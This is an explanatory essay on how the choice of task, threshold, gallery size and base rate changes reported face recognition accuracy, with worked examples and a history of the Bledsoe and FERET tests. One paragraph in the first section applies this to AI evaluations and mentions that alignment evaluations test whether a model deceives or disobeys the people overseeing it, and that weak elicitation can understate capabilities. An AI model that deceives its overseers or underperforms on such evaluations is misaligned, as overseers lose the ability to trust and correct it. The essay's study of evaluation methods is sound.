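# How the Choice of Task Changes Reported Accuracy: Face Recognition Testing and Its Lessons for AI Evaluations

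## What a face recognition test measures

Face recognition software works out whose face a picture shows, or whether two pictures show the same person. People use it to unlock their phones, airports to check travellers against their passports, and police forces to search custody photographs. Engineers have worked on it since the early 1960s. It has improved greatly, most of all since 2014, when developers adopted deep learning, which trains large neural networks on many example pictures.

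Published accuracy figures for face recognition still differ widely. *About Face* (Raji and Fried, 2021) surveyed 133 collections of face images to understand one such mismatch. In 2018, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the best-known tests, reported a failure rate of 0.2%. A year later, a report on London's Metropolitan Police found that the force's system had wrongly identified 81% of the suspects it flagged. Both figures can be correct because NIST's is a share of all searches, nearly all of which succeeded, while London's is a share of alarms and so leaves out everyone who walked past the camera without triggering one.

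"Task framing" here means the choices that turn a broad question, such as whether a system works, into a scored test. Three of these choices matter most in the history of face recognition: the task that testers set, the conditions in which the images were taken, and the threshold, which is the score at or above which the system declares a match. A fourth choice, the scoring rule (what testers count and what they divide it by), usually follows from the task.

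### From a picture to a decision

*50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) divides the work of a recognition system into two phases, enrolment and recognition. During enrolment, the operator supplies photographs of known people, and the software stores a description of each. These known faces make up the gallery. During recognition, the software compares a new picture, called the probe, with one or more of the stored descriptions.

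Face recognition software first has to find the face in an image, and every later step depends on this. Finding the face is easy in a passport photograph, where it sits in the middle of the frame. In surveillance footage, the software may miss a face that is blurred, turned away or half hidden, and it may also mistake part of the background for a face.

The software then converts the face into a template, a list of numbers. Developers want two pictures of one person to produce similar lists and pictures of two people to produce different ones, but nobody has fully managed it. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (Buolamwini, Ordóñez et al., 2020), a primer for lay readers, explains why. Hairstyle, make-up, lighting and camera angle change a person's template, while two strangers with the same style of beard, photographed in similar conditions, can have nearly identical templates.

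Next, a matching function compares two templates and returns a number called the similarity score. Each developer computes the score differently, so an 80 from one product may not be comparable to an 80 from another. The system then checks the score against a threshold. If the operator has set the threshold at 80, the system declares a match for any score of 80 or more. The operator can change the threshold without changing the rest of the software.

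A test may cover only some of these steps. In the FERET tests of the 1990s, NIST reported, some algorithms received the eye coordinates with each picture, so they could skip most of the work of finding the face. In a test on video clips, NIST required the software to find people and follow them from frame to frame, but published scores only for the final recognition, not for missed faces or misplaced boxes. Both results could be called recognition rates, but they cover different steps.

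### Four tasks

Face detection means finding where a face is in an image, without identifying whose it is. A camera app does this when it draws a square around each face before focusing.

Verification is a one-to-one comparison that tests whether two images show the same person. A phone does this when someone unlocks it with their face. The person is in effect claiming to be the phone's owner, and the system accepts or rejects the claim.

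In closed-set identification, the software searches a gallery for a person known to be in it. For example, a firm might use badge photographs of all its employees to identify people in photographs from a staff party that only employees attended. Every face has a correct match, so the software can rank the badge photographs by similarity and never has to report that a face matches nobody in the gallery. The usual measure is the rank-1 rate, the share of searches in which the right person comes first.

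In the watch-list task, also known as open-set identification, the person may not be in the gallery. A shop that checks its customers against photographs of known shoplifters has to decide whether each customer is in the gallery and, if so, who it is. Most customers won't be in it. Grother, Micheals and Phillips, in *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002 Performance Metrics*, treated this task as the general case and verification as the special case in which the list contains one person.

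The terms for these tasks are used inconsistently. "Detection" can mean finding a face in a picture or noticing that a passer-by is on a list. A 99% detection rate in a brochure could refer to either, and the second is far harder. "Identification" also has more than one definition. Buolamwini and colleagues allow "none of the above" as a correct answer to an identification query, whereas Raji and Fried define identification as matching a picture to the most similar ones in a repository, which is closer to the case where everyone pictured is known to be in the repository. Even specialists mix up the terms. Kim and colleagues write in their summary that the best "face verification systems" fail to find 0.13% of people in a gallery of 12.4 million, but this figure belongs to identification because finding someone in a gallery requires a search.

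The effect of the task is easiest to see when testers keep the pictures the same. In *Watchlist Challenge* (2024), four teams submitted four face detectors and nine recognition systems, and the organisers ran them all on one collection of unposed pictures of college students. The detectors mostly found the faces well. Results in closed-set identification varied considerably, and systems already trained on very large datasets did best. On the watch-list task, the organisers concluded that the systems still needed improvement. A reader who saw only one of these results could not infer the other two.

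### Two errors and one threshold

A verification system can make two kinds of error, and their rates have different denominators. The false match rate (called the "false accept rate" in older reports) is the share of different-person comparisons that the system wrongly declares a match. The false non-match rate is the share of same-person comparisons that it wrongly rejects.

The table below shows the decisions at three thresholds for eight pairs of photographs with invented scores, four pairs of the same person and four of different people.

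| Pair | Truth | Score | Threshold 60 | Threshold 75 | Threshold 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | same person | 96 | match | match | match |
| B | same person | 93 | match | match | match |
| C | different people | 84 | match (wrong) | match (wrong) | no match |
| D | same person | 82 | match | match | no match (wrong) |
| E | same person | 71 | match | no match (wrong) | no match (wrong) |
| F | different people | 66 | match (wrong) | no match | no match |
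| G | different people | 48 | no match | no match | no match |
| H | different people | 31 | no match | no match | no match |
| False match rate | | | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| False non-match rate | | | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

As the threshold rises, false rejections replace false matches. No threshold eliminates both, because the software scores the strangers in pair C as more alike than the two pictures of one person in pair D. The system gets six of the eight pairs right at all three thresholds, and only the mix of errors changes. A report of "75% accuracy" would be true each time but would hide that change.

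A system's operating point is the pair of error rates that results from one choice of threshold. Patrick Grother, the computer scientist who runs NIST's tests, said in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) that an algorithm's accuracy can't be expressed as a single percentage, and that the standard practice is to plot the two error rates against each other. Which error matters more depends on the use. On a phone, a false rejection means the owner spends a few seconds entering a passcode, while a false match opens the phone to a stranger. For police looking for a missing person, a false rejection may well be the worse error.

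The denominators of the error rates matter as much as the threshold. Buolamwini and colleagues imagine a system with a false match rate of 1 in 500 that controls entry to workplaces across a city of 2 million workers, and calculate that it would produce about 4,000 false matches a day. That figure is about right if each worker is compared once a day with someone else's photograph, as when a door checks each arrival against the photograph of one banned person. When people claim their own identity at the door, almost every comparison is between two images of the same person, so there are few chances for a false match. The example therefore works for a very short watch list but not for verification, even with the same software and error rate.

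Searches need their own error rates. The false alarm rate, which NIST now calls the false positive identification rate, is the share of searches for people outside the gallery that still return a match. The false negative identification rate, or miss rate, is the share of searches for people inside the gallery that fail to return the right person. NIST (2019) writes the miss rate as depending on the number of people in the gallery, the number of candidates that somebody examines, and the threshold, so a miss rate reported without all three is hard to interpret.

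Grother's slides illustrate the last two with a search that returns eight candidates, whose scores run from 3.142 and 2.998 down to 0.016. Under one policy, which NIST calls investigation, a human reviewer looks at all eight, which amounts to a threshold of zero. Under the other, only candidates scoring above 3.0 count, so the search returns one name. If the person sought is the runner-up at 2.998, the reviewer sees the right face only under the first policy. But under that policy the reviewer also gets eight faces when the person sought isn't in the gallery.

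### The pictures and the people in them

The error rates at a given threshold vary with the images being compared. Poor light, blur and a turned head lower the scores of same-person pairs, which increases false rejections. The choice of people also matters. Buolamwini and colleagues cite tests in which systems made about one false match in 10,000 comparisons across a population of mixed ages and countries. When the testers compared only people of the same age group and region, the false match rate was about 20 times higher. This can happen with the same software and threshold, because people who resemble each other are harder to tell apart. The first figure would be almost useless to a company whose staff are mostly of one age and origin.

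In its work on demographic differences, NIST took the threshold that gave a false match rate of 0.00003 on one set of mugshots and applied it to comparisons within and between many groups of people. Because the threshold was the same throughout, differences in the false match rate had to come from the people and their pictures. Testers who also vary the threshold can't separate its effect from that of the people and pictures.

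### Bledsoe's mugshot book

Face recognition results have depended on how the task is framed since the field began. In *A Facial Recognition Project Report*, Bledsoe (1963) proposed to test whether a machine could solve a deliberately simplified problem, with sharp photographs all taken from a single view. By March 1964 he had moved on to photographs with varying angles and lighting, and he concluded that machine recognition of a large sample of people was "beyond the state of the art".

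Bledsoe then changed the task. The University of Texas at Austin's *In Memoriam Woodrow Wilson Bledsoe* describes the system he built in 1964 and 1965 with Helen Chan and Charles Bisson. A human operator used an electronic tablet to mark points on each photograph, such as the centres of the pupils, the corners of the eyes and the point of the widow's peak. The computer used these points to calculate 20 distances, including the width of the mouth. An operator could process about 40 pictures an hour. Since a turned head changes the distances, the program estimated the tilt, lean and rotation of each head and corrected for them, using a standard head that Bledsoe had derived from measurements of seven real heads. It then returned the records whose distances were closest to those of the new photograph.

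Bledsoe's measure of success suited the job of searching a large book of mugshots. He divided the length of the list the computer returned by the number of records in the book, assuming the right face was somewhere in the list. In a book of 2,000 faces, a list of 20 that contains the right man scores 1%, and a detective has to look at only 20 pictures instead of 2,000. That result is very useful, but it counts as a failure by the rank-1 measure if the right man is last of the 20. Bledsoe's measure also can't be used for the watch-list question, because it applies only when the man is in the book.

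After Bledsoe left the company in 1966, Peter Hart and others at the Stanford Research Institute continued the project. In experiments with over 2,000 photographs, the computer consistently beat humans at the same recognition tasks. "It really worked!" Hart recalled in 1996. Progress must explain some of the difference between that verdict and the gloomy one of 1964, but some is surely due to the new division of labour, in which a person examined the photographs and the computer did the arithmetic.

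### Kinds of evidence

Another of Bledsoe's contracts shows why it matters where a test takes place. The magazine *McCall's* wanted a computer to read its subscribers' addresses, which it printed from punched metal plates. According to the University of Texas at Austin memorial, Bledsoe's program met the agreed error limit on the sample data but failed on the real plates. The magazine had been punching new addresses over cancelled ones, and the leftover marks caused the program's errors.

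Evidence about face recognition comes from several sources. Theory shows what follows from the definitions for any software, such as how the false alarm rate grows with the size of the gallery. In a laboratory test, an organisation such as NIST runs many systems on the same images and knows who is in each one, so it can count both kinds of error exactly, though only for those images. Anyone can download and run a public benchmark, which makes systems easy to compare but also lets developers tune them to the test. Field trials use real cameras and real crowds. They readily reveal false alarms, but the police rarely know how many wanted people walked past unnoticed, unless they send through volunteers whose faces are on the watchlist. An audit here means a check by outsiders who often can't see inside the product. It can show what a customer would get at the settings the auditor chose, but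 vendors may object to those settings.

Tests of general-purpose AI models now raise similar questions. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example by guiding someone towards a biological weapon or by breaking into computer networks. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as intended, including when it could deceive or disobey the people in charge of it. Several leading developers have adopted safety policies that commit them to strengthen safeguards or hold a model back if its result passes a stated level, called the decision threshold. If the result depends heavily on how the evaluators framed the task, the release decision may too. The incentives can also be the opposite of those in face recognition. A vendor of face recognition software wants a high score, whereas a developer in a hurry to release a model may be content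 with a low score for hacking. It therefore matters how hard the evaluators tried to get the model's best performance, an effort known as elicitation.

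## Theory: why one system has many accuracy figures

Testers can score verification, closed-set identification and the watch-list task from one table of similarity scores. Grother and colleagues designed NIST's 2002 vendor test that way. The software compared every probe with every enrolled image, and the testers calculated results for each task from the stored scores. When the scores are fixed, any difference between the results comes from what the testers count.

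### The watch list as the general case

The watch-list task needs two groups of probes: people who are on the list, and strangers who aren't. For the listed people, testers calculate the detection-and-identification rate at a threshold t and a rank r:

DI(t, r) = (listed people whose own entry scores at least t and ranks r or better) ÷ (all listed people searched)

For the strangers, they calculate the false alarm rate:

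FA(t) = (strangers whose highest score against anyone on the list is at least t) ÷ (all strangers searched)

In this invented example, testers search a list of photographs for five people who are on it and five strangers who are not. For four of the listed people, the highest-scoring photograph is their own, with scores of 95, 88, 74 and 58. The fifth scores 70 against her own photograph but 72 against somebody else's. The strangers' highest scores are 83, 69, 61, 52 and 40.

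| Threshold | Listed people found at rank 1 | Strangers who trigger an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 60 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 80 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 90 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The top row is closed-set identification. Phillips, Grother and Micheals (2011), in *Evaluation Methods in Face Recognition*, define it as the watch-list task with no strangers among the probes and a threshold of minus infinity, which corresponds to a false alarm rate of 1.0. The 2003 metrics paper calls the false alarm rate "undefined" here, because with no strangers its denominator is zero. The two descriptions are compatible, because the test includes no strangers, but if it did, the system would always name the wrong person for them.

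A closed-set score therefore leaves out every false alarm. The 80% in the top row would be the same whether the strangers had all scored 5 or all scored 99, although the system would work well for a watch list in the first case and be useless in the second. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) reports that most academic research still tests closed-set identification, while real searches have to handle people who aren't enrolled.

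A threshold also rejects some correct matches. In an example with a gallery of 800 people, Phillips, Grother and Micheals compared the closed-set result with the result at a false alarm rate of 0.98. The threshold at that rate rejects only 2% of people who are not in the gallery, yet the identification rate was noticeably lower than the closed-set result, because a fair number of correct matches had very low scores.

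Verification, such as unlocking a phone with a face, is the watch-list task with only one person on the list. That person always ranks first, so only the threshold matters. The detection-and-identification rate is then the share of same-person comparisons that the system accepts, and the false alarm rate is the false match rate.

Even the general case has no separate measure for alarms that give the wrong name. At a threshold of 60, the system in the example raises an alarm for the fifth listed person but names someone else. The false alarm rate covers only strangers, so this error counts only as a miss, even though the police may visit the person wrongly named.

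### How false alarms grow with the gallery

A stranger checked against a list of N people goes through N comparisons, and any one of them can raise the alarm. The Cambridge computer scientist John Daugman, in *Statistical Demands of Identification versus Verification*, starts from the chance that none of them does. If each comparison has a false match rate of f, it passes without a false match with probability 1 − f. If the comparisons are independent, all N pass with probability (1 − f)^N. The chance of at least one false match is what remains:

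FA = 1 − (1 − f)^N

| People in the gallery | False alarm rate if f = 0.1% | False alarm rate if f = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 200 | 18% | 0.02% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 1% |

With a false match rate of 0.1%, a system rejects 999 of every 1,000 impostors who each claim one identity. If the same software searches a gallery of 3,000 people at the same threshold, about 95% of people who are not in the gallery set off a false alarm. Calling the system "99.9% accurate" would therefore be misleading for gallery searches, though fair for checking claimed identities. For a gallery of N people and a false match rate of f, the false alarm rate is close to N × f when that product is small. Daugman notes that a system that searches N people therefore has to be roughly N times better than a verifier to give similar odds against a false match.

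An operator can achieve this by raising the threshold, but the system will then miss more genuine matches. The number of extra misses depends on how quickly strangers' scores thin out towards the top of the range. *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches* describes iris recognition as a favourable case because strangers' scores thin out so fast that a tiny change in the threshold is enough for a database the size of a country. A biometric with a longer tail of high-scoring strangers needs a bigger change and loses more genuine matches.

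The formula assumes that a false match with one person in the gallery makes a false match with the next no more likely. In practice, some strangers look like many people, and some photographs are so poor that they resemble many faces. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the average false match rate is 0.1%, but that all the false matches come from one stranger in ten. Those strangers have a rate of 1% each, so a search of 3,000 people almost always produces an alarm for them and never for the others. The false alarm rate is then 10% instead of 95%. Although the formula can be far off, N × f is still a ceiling, because the number of strangers who trigger an alarm can't exceed the number of false matches. At a false match rate of one in a million, a gallery of 3,000 can't give a false alarm rate above 0.3%, provided that the false match rate is right for those strangers and that gallery.

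Some software also makes the score for two photographs depend on who else is in the gallery. In the 2002 test, vendors could normalise their scores, for example by subtracting the average of the probe's scores against the whole gallery and dividing by the standard deviation of those scores. Grother and colleagues point out that this turns even verification into a one-to-many operation.

### Why the exponential model failed

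The same reasoning seems to give the rank-1 rate in closed-set identification. The right person comes first if none of the other G − 1 people in a gallery of G scores higher. The binomial model assumes that each of them has the same independent chance f of scoring higher, so the rank-1 rate is (1 − f)^(G − 1), which falls exponentially as the gallery grows.

*Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002* (Phillips, Grother and colleagues, 2003) compared the model with results from galleries of up to 37,437 people, and the model failed badly. Eyematic's system ranked the right person first in 65% of searches of the full gallery. With f at 0.1%, the model predicts a rate of about 5 in 100 million billion, far lower than the 1 in 37,437 expected from picking a name at random. The model also gives no way to choose f, because f depends on a threshold and closed-set identification doesn't have one. It also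 ignores how high the correct matches score.

With f chosen to fit the full gallery (0.00115%), the formula gives the right rate there, but its curve still has the wrong shape. The measured rates fell in a straight line against the logarithm of the gallery size, so each tenfold increase lowered the rate by about the same number of percentage points. The table below shows what both formulas predict for other gallery sizes, starting from the measured 65%.

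| People in the gallery | Binomial model | Straight line against the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 99% | 78% |
| 37,437 | 65% | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 54% |

The binomial model's main flaw is that it treats all probes as equally easy to confuse. Suppose half the probes are clear photographs, for which any given stranger in the gallery has a one-in-a-billion chance of outscoring the correct match, and half are poor ones, for which the chance is one in a thousand. In a gallery of 10,000, the system identifies nearly all the clear probes and almost none of the poor ones, so its rank-1 rate is about 50%. In a gallery of a million, the rate is still about 50%, because the system still identifies nearly all the clear probes and was already missing almost all the poor ones. The binomial model, given the average chance of 0.05%, predicts a rate below 1% for the smaller gallery.

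Phillips and colleagues proposed a replacement, the moment model, that allows for this. Let m(t) be the distribution of correct-match scores and N(t) the share of different-person scores below t. A correct match with score t comes first if all the others fall below it, which happens with probability N(t)^(G − 1). Averaging over the correct-match scores gives

rank-1 rate = ∫ N(t)^(G − 1) m(t) dt

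With a gallery of two, this equals the area under the curve that plots how often a verification system accepts genuine pairs against how often it makes false matches. The model reproduced the straight-line decline but usually predicted lower rates than the test measured. The 2003 report attributes the low predictions to the assumption of independence, which the moment model also makes.

*Predicting Performance in Large-Scale Identification Systems by Score Resampling* (Tulyakov and Govindaraju, 2012) measured how much that assumption matters. It used 5,982 searches by each of two face matchers, with 2,991 scores per search, and shuffled the different-person scores between searches. The shuffle kept the overall distribution of scores and removed only the connection between scores from the same search. One matcher's rank-1 rate fell from 81.1% to 73.8%, and the other's from 77.4% to 66.9%.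 In the real searches, a probe that scored high against strangers also tended to score high against the right person, so the right person stayed ahead. A prediction from pooled scores puts those high stranger scores into searches where the correct score is low.

They also found an error in the opposite direction. The formula overestimates the rank-1 rate when it has too few different-person scores, because the sample then contains hardly any of the rare strangers who score very high. They recommend at least 30 times as many different-person scores as there are people in the gallery. At one sample size the two errors cancelled out and the prediction matched the true 81.1%, so a correct prediction on one gallery is weak evidence that the method works.

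### Converting one figure into another

*The Relation Between the ROC Curve and the CMC* (Bolle, Connell and colleagues, 2005) argues that identification results can be calculated from verification results if both tasks use the same scores, and that the identification curve adds no information to the two verification error rates. The derivation treats all same-person scores as draws from one distribution and all different-person scores as independent draws from another.

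However, some people are harder to recognise than others. *Relating ROC and CMC Curves* (Ross, 2016) gives an example in which the same verification curve goes with a rank-1 rate of either 82% or 55%. Ross and Brian DeCann reassigned real scores among invented people, making some hard to recognise and others easy to mistake for someone else, without changing the overall set of scores. For gait recognition, the rank-1 rate fell from 99% to 75%. For a commercial face matcher tested on 240 people, it fell only from 100% to 99.7%.

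*On the Relation Between ROC and CMC* (2023) derives an exact conversion between verification and search accuracy for a single person, assuming each person has their own score distributions. The conversion is no longer exact when testers pool everyone's scores. The loss is minor for a strong face matcher and a small gallery, since there are few errors to redistribute among people, but a pooled verification rate isn't enough to predict how a weaker system will perform in searches.

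### A scaling law for very large galleries

Some galleries are far larger than any test. Kim and colleagues mention India's Aadhaar identity system, which holds biometric data, including face images, on over 1.4 billion people. Estimating accuracy at that size requires a formula that extends a curve measured on fewer people.

Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, began with the simpler problem of identifying people in an anonymous database from facts such as age and postcode. If four records share the same facts, a guess among them is right a quarter of the time. The share of people correctly identified, which they call correctness (κ), therefore depends only on how many people share each combination of facts.

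They modelled those groups with a Pitman–Yor process, a standard statistical description of how a population splits into groups as it grows. Each newcomer either joins an existing group, with a probability that rises with the size of the group, or starts a new one. Two parameters, d and α, control how readily new groups form. Averaging over all the ways the population could split gives the expected correctness among n people:

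κ(n) = (1 / (n d)) × [ Γ(1 + α) Γ(n + d + α) / (Γ(d + α) Γ(n + α)) − α ]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. When d is between 0 and 1, the expression shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(d − 1) for large n, so each tenfold increase in the population multiplies correctness by about the same factor. If d is close to 1, so is that factor, and correctness declines slowly. Rocher and colleagues restate the two parameters as entropy, which measures how much the data distinguish people on average, and tail complexity, which measures how unevenly people fall into large and small groups.

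To fit the law, a researcher needs correctness at two or more gallery sizes. A numerical search finds the parameters that minimise the squared differences between measured and predicted values, giving more weight to larger galleries. In one example, correctness of 99% among 100 people and 80% among 1,000 gives a forecast of 21% among 10,000. A straight line against the logarithm of gallery size would have given 61%.

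Faces don't form groups of identical records, and Rocher and colleagues acknowledge that the theory gives no guarantee for them. They treat the template as a kind of fingerprint and the rank-1 rate as correctness, then test whether the theory's curve fits. It usually did better than the alternatives across 476 curves of many kinds. For the machine-learning methods, which include face recognition, its typical error was 10 percentage points when forecasting accuracy in a population ten times larger than the sample, compared with 17.5 points for an exponential decay and 26 for a quadratic in the logarithm.

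The law also distinguishes methods that perform similarly in a small test. Among 100 people, a program that identifies authors from their writing did about as well as FaceNet, Google's face recognition system from the mid-2010s. The law predicts that the authorship program's accuracy drops sharply once the population passes 100 to 1,000 people, while FaceNet's falls so slowly that it would still correctly identify 62% of people among 7.53 billion from a single photograph.

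The 62% forecast is very uncertain. The measurements behind it, which Rocher and colleagues took from the public MegaFace benchmark, stop at about a million photographs, so the forecast extrapolates more than 7,000-fold. The largest extrapolation in the validation was 1,000-fold, and there the typical error for machine-learning methods was 23 percentage points. The law also assumes that everyone added to the gallery comes from the same distribution as the people already in it. FaceNet is an old system, so the figure doesn't show how well current software would do.

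Correctness is also a closed-set measure. *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* (Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher, 2025) cites the research in warning that nationwide policing could bring far lower accuracy and more false matches. The law supports the concern about accuracy, but it doesn't account for searches for people who aren't in the database. Supporting the claim about false matches requires a calculation like Daugman's and a false match rate at the threshold the police would use.

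### Rare people and wrong alerts

The gallery determines how often a stranger triggers an alarm. How much to trust an alarm also depends on the base rate, the share of passers-by who are in the gallery.

Suppose 10,000 people walk past a camera and 10 of them are on the watchlist. The system finds 90% of those 10 and has a false alarm rate of 0.1%. It raises 9 correct alerts, misses one person and wrongly flags about 10 of the 9,990 people who are not on the list. It classifies 9,989 people correctly, for an overall accuracy of 99.89%, but about 10 of its 19 alerts are wrong. A system that never raised an alert would be right about all 9,990 people not on the list and score 99.90%.

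Overall accuracy is nearly useless here because the strangers swamp it. The share of alerts that are correct is more informative. With b for the base rate, D for the detection-and-identification rate and F for the false alarm rate, and leaving aside listed people whom the system flags under the wrong name, it is

b D ÷ (b D + (1 − b) F)

This figure changes with the number of listed people in the crowd, even when the software stays the same. If 100 of the 10,000 passers-by are on the list, about 10% of alerts are wrong, but if only one is on the list, about 92% of alerts are wrong. The Metropolitan Police's 81% therefore depends on how many wanted people passed the cameras, as well as on the software.

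A longer list raises the false alarm rate. Suppose the list in the example has 3,000 names and the police add 3,000 more, all of people who never visit that street. False alarms roughly double, to 20, while correct alerts stay at 9, so about 69% of alerts are now wrong.

### Where the error rates come from

All these formulas take error rates as inputs, and those rates have to be measured. Because the rates differ between groups of people even at the same threshold, Grother and colleagues advise against resetting the threshold for each group to keep the false match rate constant. Doing so would make the system look more consistent across groups than any operator could make it in practice. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023) reports that demographic differences in one-to-one comparisons don't necessarily carry over to one-to-many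 searches.

Image quality can affect accuracy even more. In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) set a threshold using clear mugshots and then degraded the probes, in the worst case by shrinking them to 14 by 14 pixels and enlarging them again. With badly degraded probes, the system recognised fewer than 2% of enrolled people as enrolled but still rejected nearly all strangers. On a street where few passers-by are on the list, its accuracy would be close to the 99.90% of a system that never raises an alarm.

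Pangelinan and colleagues propose replacing the threshold with a vote, in which the system declares a match only if ten separately trained matchers all rank the same person first. On degraded probes, this did about as well overall as a threshold that was reset for each condition, which no operator could do in advance. The operator still has to choose the number of matchers. On the worst probes, in a gallery of 12,926 people with one photograph each, two matchers agreed on a name for 52% of enrolled people and correctly rejected 75% of strangers. With ten matchers, the figures were 28% and 98%.

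## Government tests from 1994 to 2002

Before 1994, papers on face recognition usually reported that their methods identified more than 95% of faces correctly, but most used collections of fewer than 50 people. The US Department of Defense started the Face Recognition Technology (FERET) programme in September 1993, partly to find out how good the methods really were. Phillips, Moon and colleagues (1998) explain in *The FERET Evaluation Methodology for Face-Recognition Algorithms* that the earlier papers couldn't show this because only a few research groups had used a common set of photographs, and even fewer had kept their training pictures separate from their test pictures.

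Each group had also collected pictures that suited the problem it was working on. The largest collection mentioned by Phillips, Rauss and Der (1996), in *FERET (Face Recognition Technology) Recognition Algorithm Development and Test Results*, belonged to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It held about 7,500 images, all full-face and taken under controlled lighting, with the eyes always in the same place. Software tested on those pictures never has to find a face or recognize one that is turned, so even an accurate high score is poor evidence of how well it would recognize people in mugshots.

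### The first FERET tests

The US Army Research Laboratory ran the first tests in August 1994. In the main test, the software searched a gallery of 317 people. A false-alarm test imitated an airport where suspects are rare. Its gallery had only 25 people, and 204 of its 305 probes showed people outside the gallery. A rotation test used a gallery of turned heads.

The systems' ranking depended on the test. In the main test, the University of Southern California (USC) system was better than those from MIT and Rutgers University at matching a turned head to a full-face photograph. When the gallery photographs also showed turned heads, the USC system came last of the three.

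The Laboratory had mistakenly included 180 photographs in which the face was much smaller than the specification allowed. It left these out of the main scores, but MIT and USC volunteered to be scored again with them included, and both did 8 to 9% worse. The gallery also grew from 317 to 498 images, so the drop reflects the larger gallery as well as the harder pictures.

The testers knew that software might match people by their clothes, since two photographs from one session show the same shirt. To check for this, they reversed the contrast of the clothing in some probes. In the next round, in March 1995, the reversal made little difference to the scores, which suggests that the software was using the face. The check didn't cover hairstyle or lighting, which also tend to stay the same within a session.

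The March 1995 round had a gallery of 831 people and 463 probes taken on a different day from the gallery photograph. MIT and USC were almost level on photographs from the same session, and the best system ranked the right person first for 93% of those probes. On photographs from another day, USC's rate was between 57% and 58% and MIT's was 39%.

### One run, many tests

Phillips and colleagues designed the round of testing that began in September 1996 so that they could choose the gallery and probes after the software had run. By then FERET had 14,126 photographs of 1,199 people, from 15 sessions over three years. The government had given developers about a third of the sets of photographs and kept the rest secret for testing. Each group taking the test received 3,323 photographs of "known" faces and 3,816 to compare with them. It had three days to produce a similarity score for every pair,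 more than 12 million in all.

The photographs had random names, and the software had to treat each one as a different person, even where several showed the same face. The testers, who knew the identities, could then pick any of the known photographs as a gallery and any of the others as probes, and look up the existing scores. For example, they could search a gallery of 200 people with photographs from the same session, then with photographs from a year later, and then repeat both searches with 1,000 people. Because the software didn't run again, any difference between these results had to come from the choice of gallery and probes.

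This works only if developers finish training before the test, because scores from software tuned to one gallery would be valid only for that gallery. But the rule excludes methods that specialise in telling the enrolled people apart, even though a firm with 200 employees might want such a method. At least one group adapted a method of this kind so that it could take part.

Developers had already received some of the photographs in the galleries and probe sets, so the scores come partly from familiar pictures. Developers could also train on photographs from outside FERET.

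### Same session or another day

MIT took the fully automatic version of the test in September 1996, and USC took it in March 1997. The table compares their rank-1 rates with MIT's earlier result.

| Group and date | People in the gallery | Same session | Another day |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, March 1995 | 831 | 93% | 39% |
| MIT, September 1996 | 1,196 | 87% | 51% |
| USC, March 1997 | 1,196 | 95% | 57–58% |

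On photographs from the same session, USC's system already matched the accuracy reported in the early papers, with a gallery more than 20 times larger. It was wrong about four times in ten when the photographs were taken on different days. Most uses of face recognition involve such photographs, so the second result is more relevant.

Progress also looks different in the two columns. MIT's same-session rate fell between 1995 and 1996, while its rate on other days rose by 12 points. That rise is good evidence of improvement, because the gallery had grown and the probes now included photographs taken more than a year after the gallery picture. The rise from 87% to 95%, however, compares two groups, so it doesn't show that any one system improved in six months.

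Accuracy also depended on which people were in the gallery. Phillips and colleagues divided the gallery into six smaller, non-overlapping ones of about 200 people each and averaged the rank-1 rates of ten systems on each. These averages ranged from 80% to 94% for photographs from the same session, and from 24% to 69% for photographs from another day, which were available for five of the galleries.

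Elapsed time doesn't explain the 24%. The average gap between photographs in that gallery was 9.9 months, but the systems averaged 52% on another gallery with a gap of 10.7 months. The crew had to reassemble the equipment for each session, and the testers filled the galleries in the order in which the photographs were taken, so differences between sessions may be responsible. Two laboratories that each had only one of these galleries could have published figures that differed by a factor of nearly three.

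### Finding the face

All ten systems in those averages received the eye positions with every picture. Only MIT and USC also took the version of the test in which the software had to find the face itself. Since both versions used the same pictures, the difference between a group's two results measures how much accuracy the whole system loses when it has to find the face.

Phillips and colleagues published that comparison as curves, without stating the size of the gap. The ten-system averages can't be used to estimate it, because they include weak systems and come from smaller galleries. The average for systems given eye positions never rose above 94% on same-session photographs, yet USC's fully automatic system reached 95% in a gallery six times as large. The groups' systems differed enough to hide the benefit of being given eye positions. Most of the detailed FERET results, including all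 the verification results below, are for software that was given the eye positions.

### Good at searching, poor at verification

Rizvi, Phillips and Moon (1998), in *The FERET Verification Testing Protocol for Face Recognition Algorithms*, used the same stored scores to calculate how well the systems would verify a claimed identity. They summarised each system by its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the false match rate equals the false non-match rate.

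| Photographs compared | Average of ten systems | Best system |
|---|---|---|
| Same session, different expression | 4% | 1% |
| Same day, different camera and lighting | 16% | 6% |
| Another day | 19% | 12% |
| At least a year apart | 23% | 14% |

The ranking of the systems changed with the task. MIT's 1996 system placed in the top three each time the testers searched one of the five smaller galleries with photographs from another day. In verification with the same 722 probes, it tied for sixth with an equal error rate of 20%, slightly worse than the 19% of a simple baseline that the testers had built from a well-known method. In March 1997, USC beat the University of Maryland at identification overall, but Maryland beat USC at verification in three of the four categories.

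This can happen because the two tasks use the scores differently. In a search, the software ranks one probe's scores against each other, so the ranking does not change if poor lighting lowers them all by the same amount. Verification applies one threshold to every probe, so the same drop can make the software reject a correct match. A system whose scores shift from picture to picture may therefore search well but verify badly. A buyer who wanted to control a door could have chosen the wrong system by relying on the search test.

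The verification results also show progress on the same pictures and the same task. Maryland took the test in September 1996 and again in March 1997, and its equal error rate fell from 22% to 12% on photographs taken on different days and from 7% to 1% on photographs from the same session.

### Commercial systems

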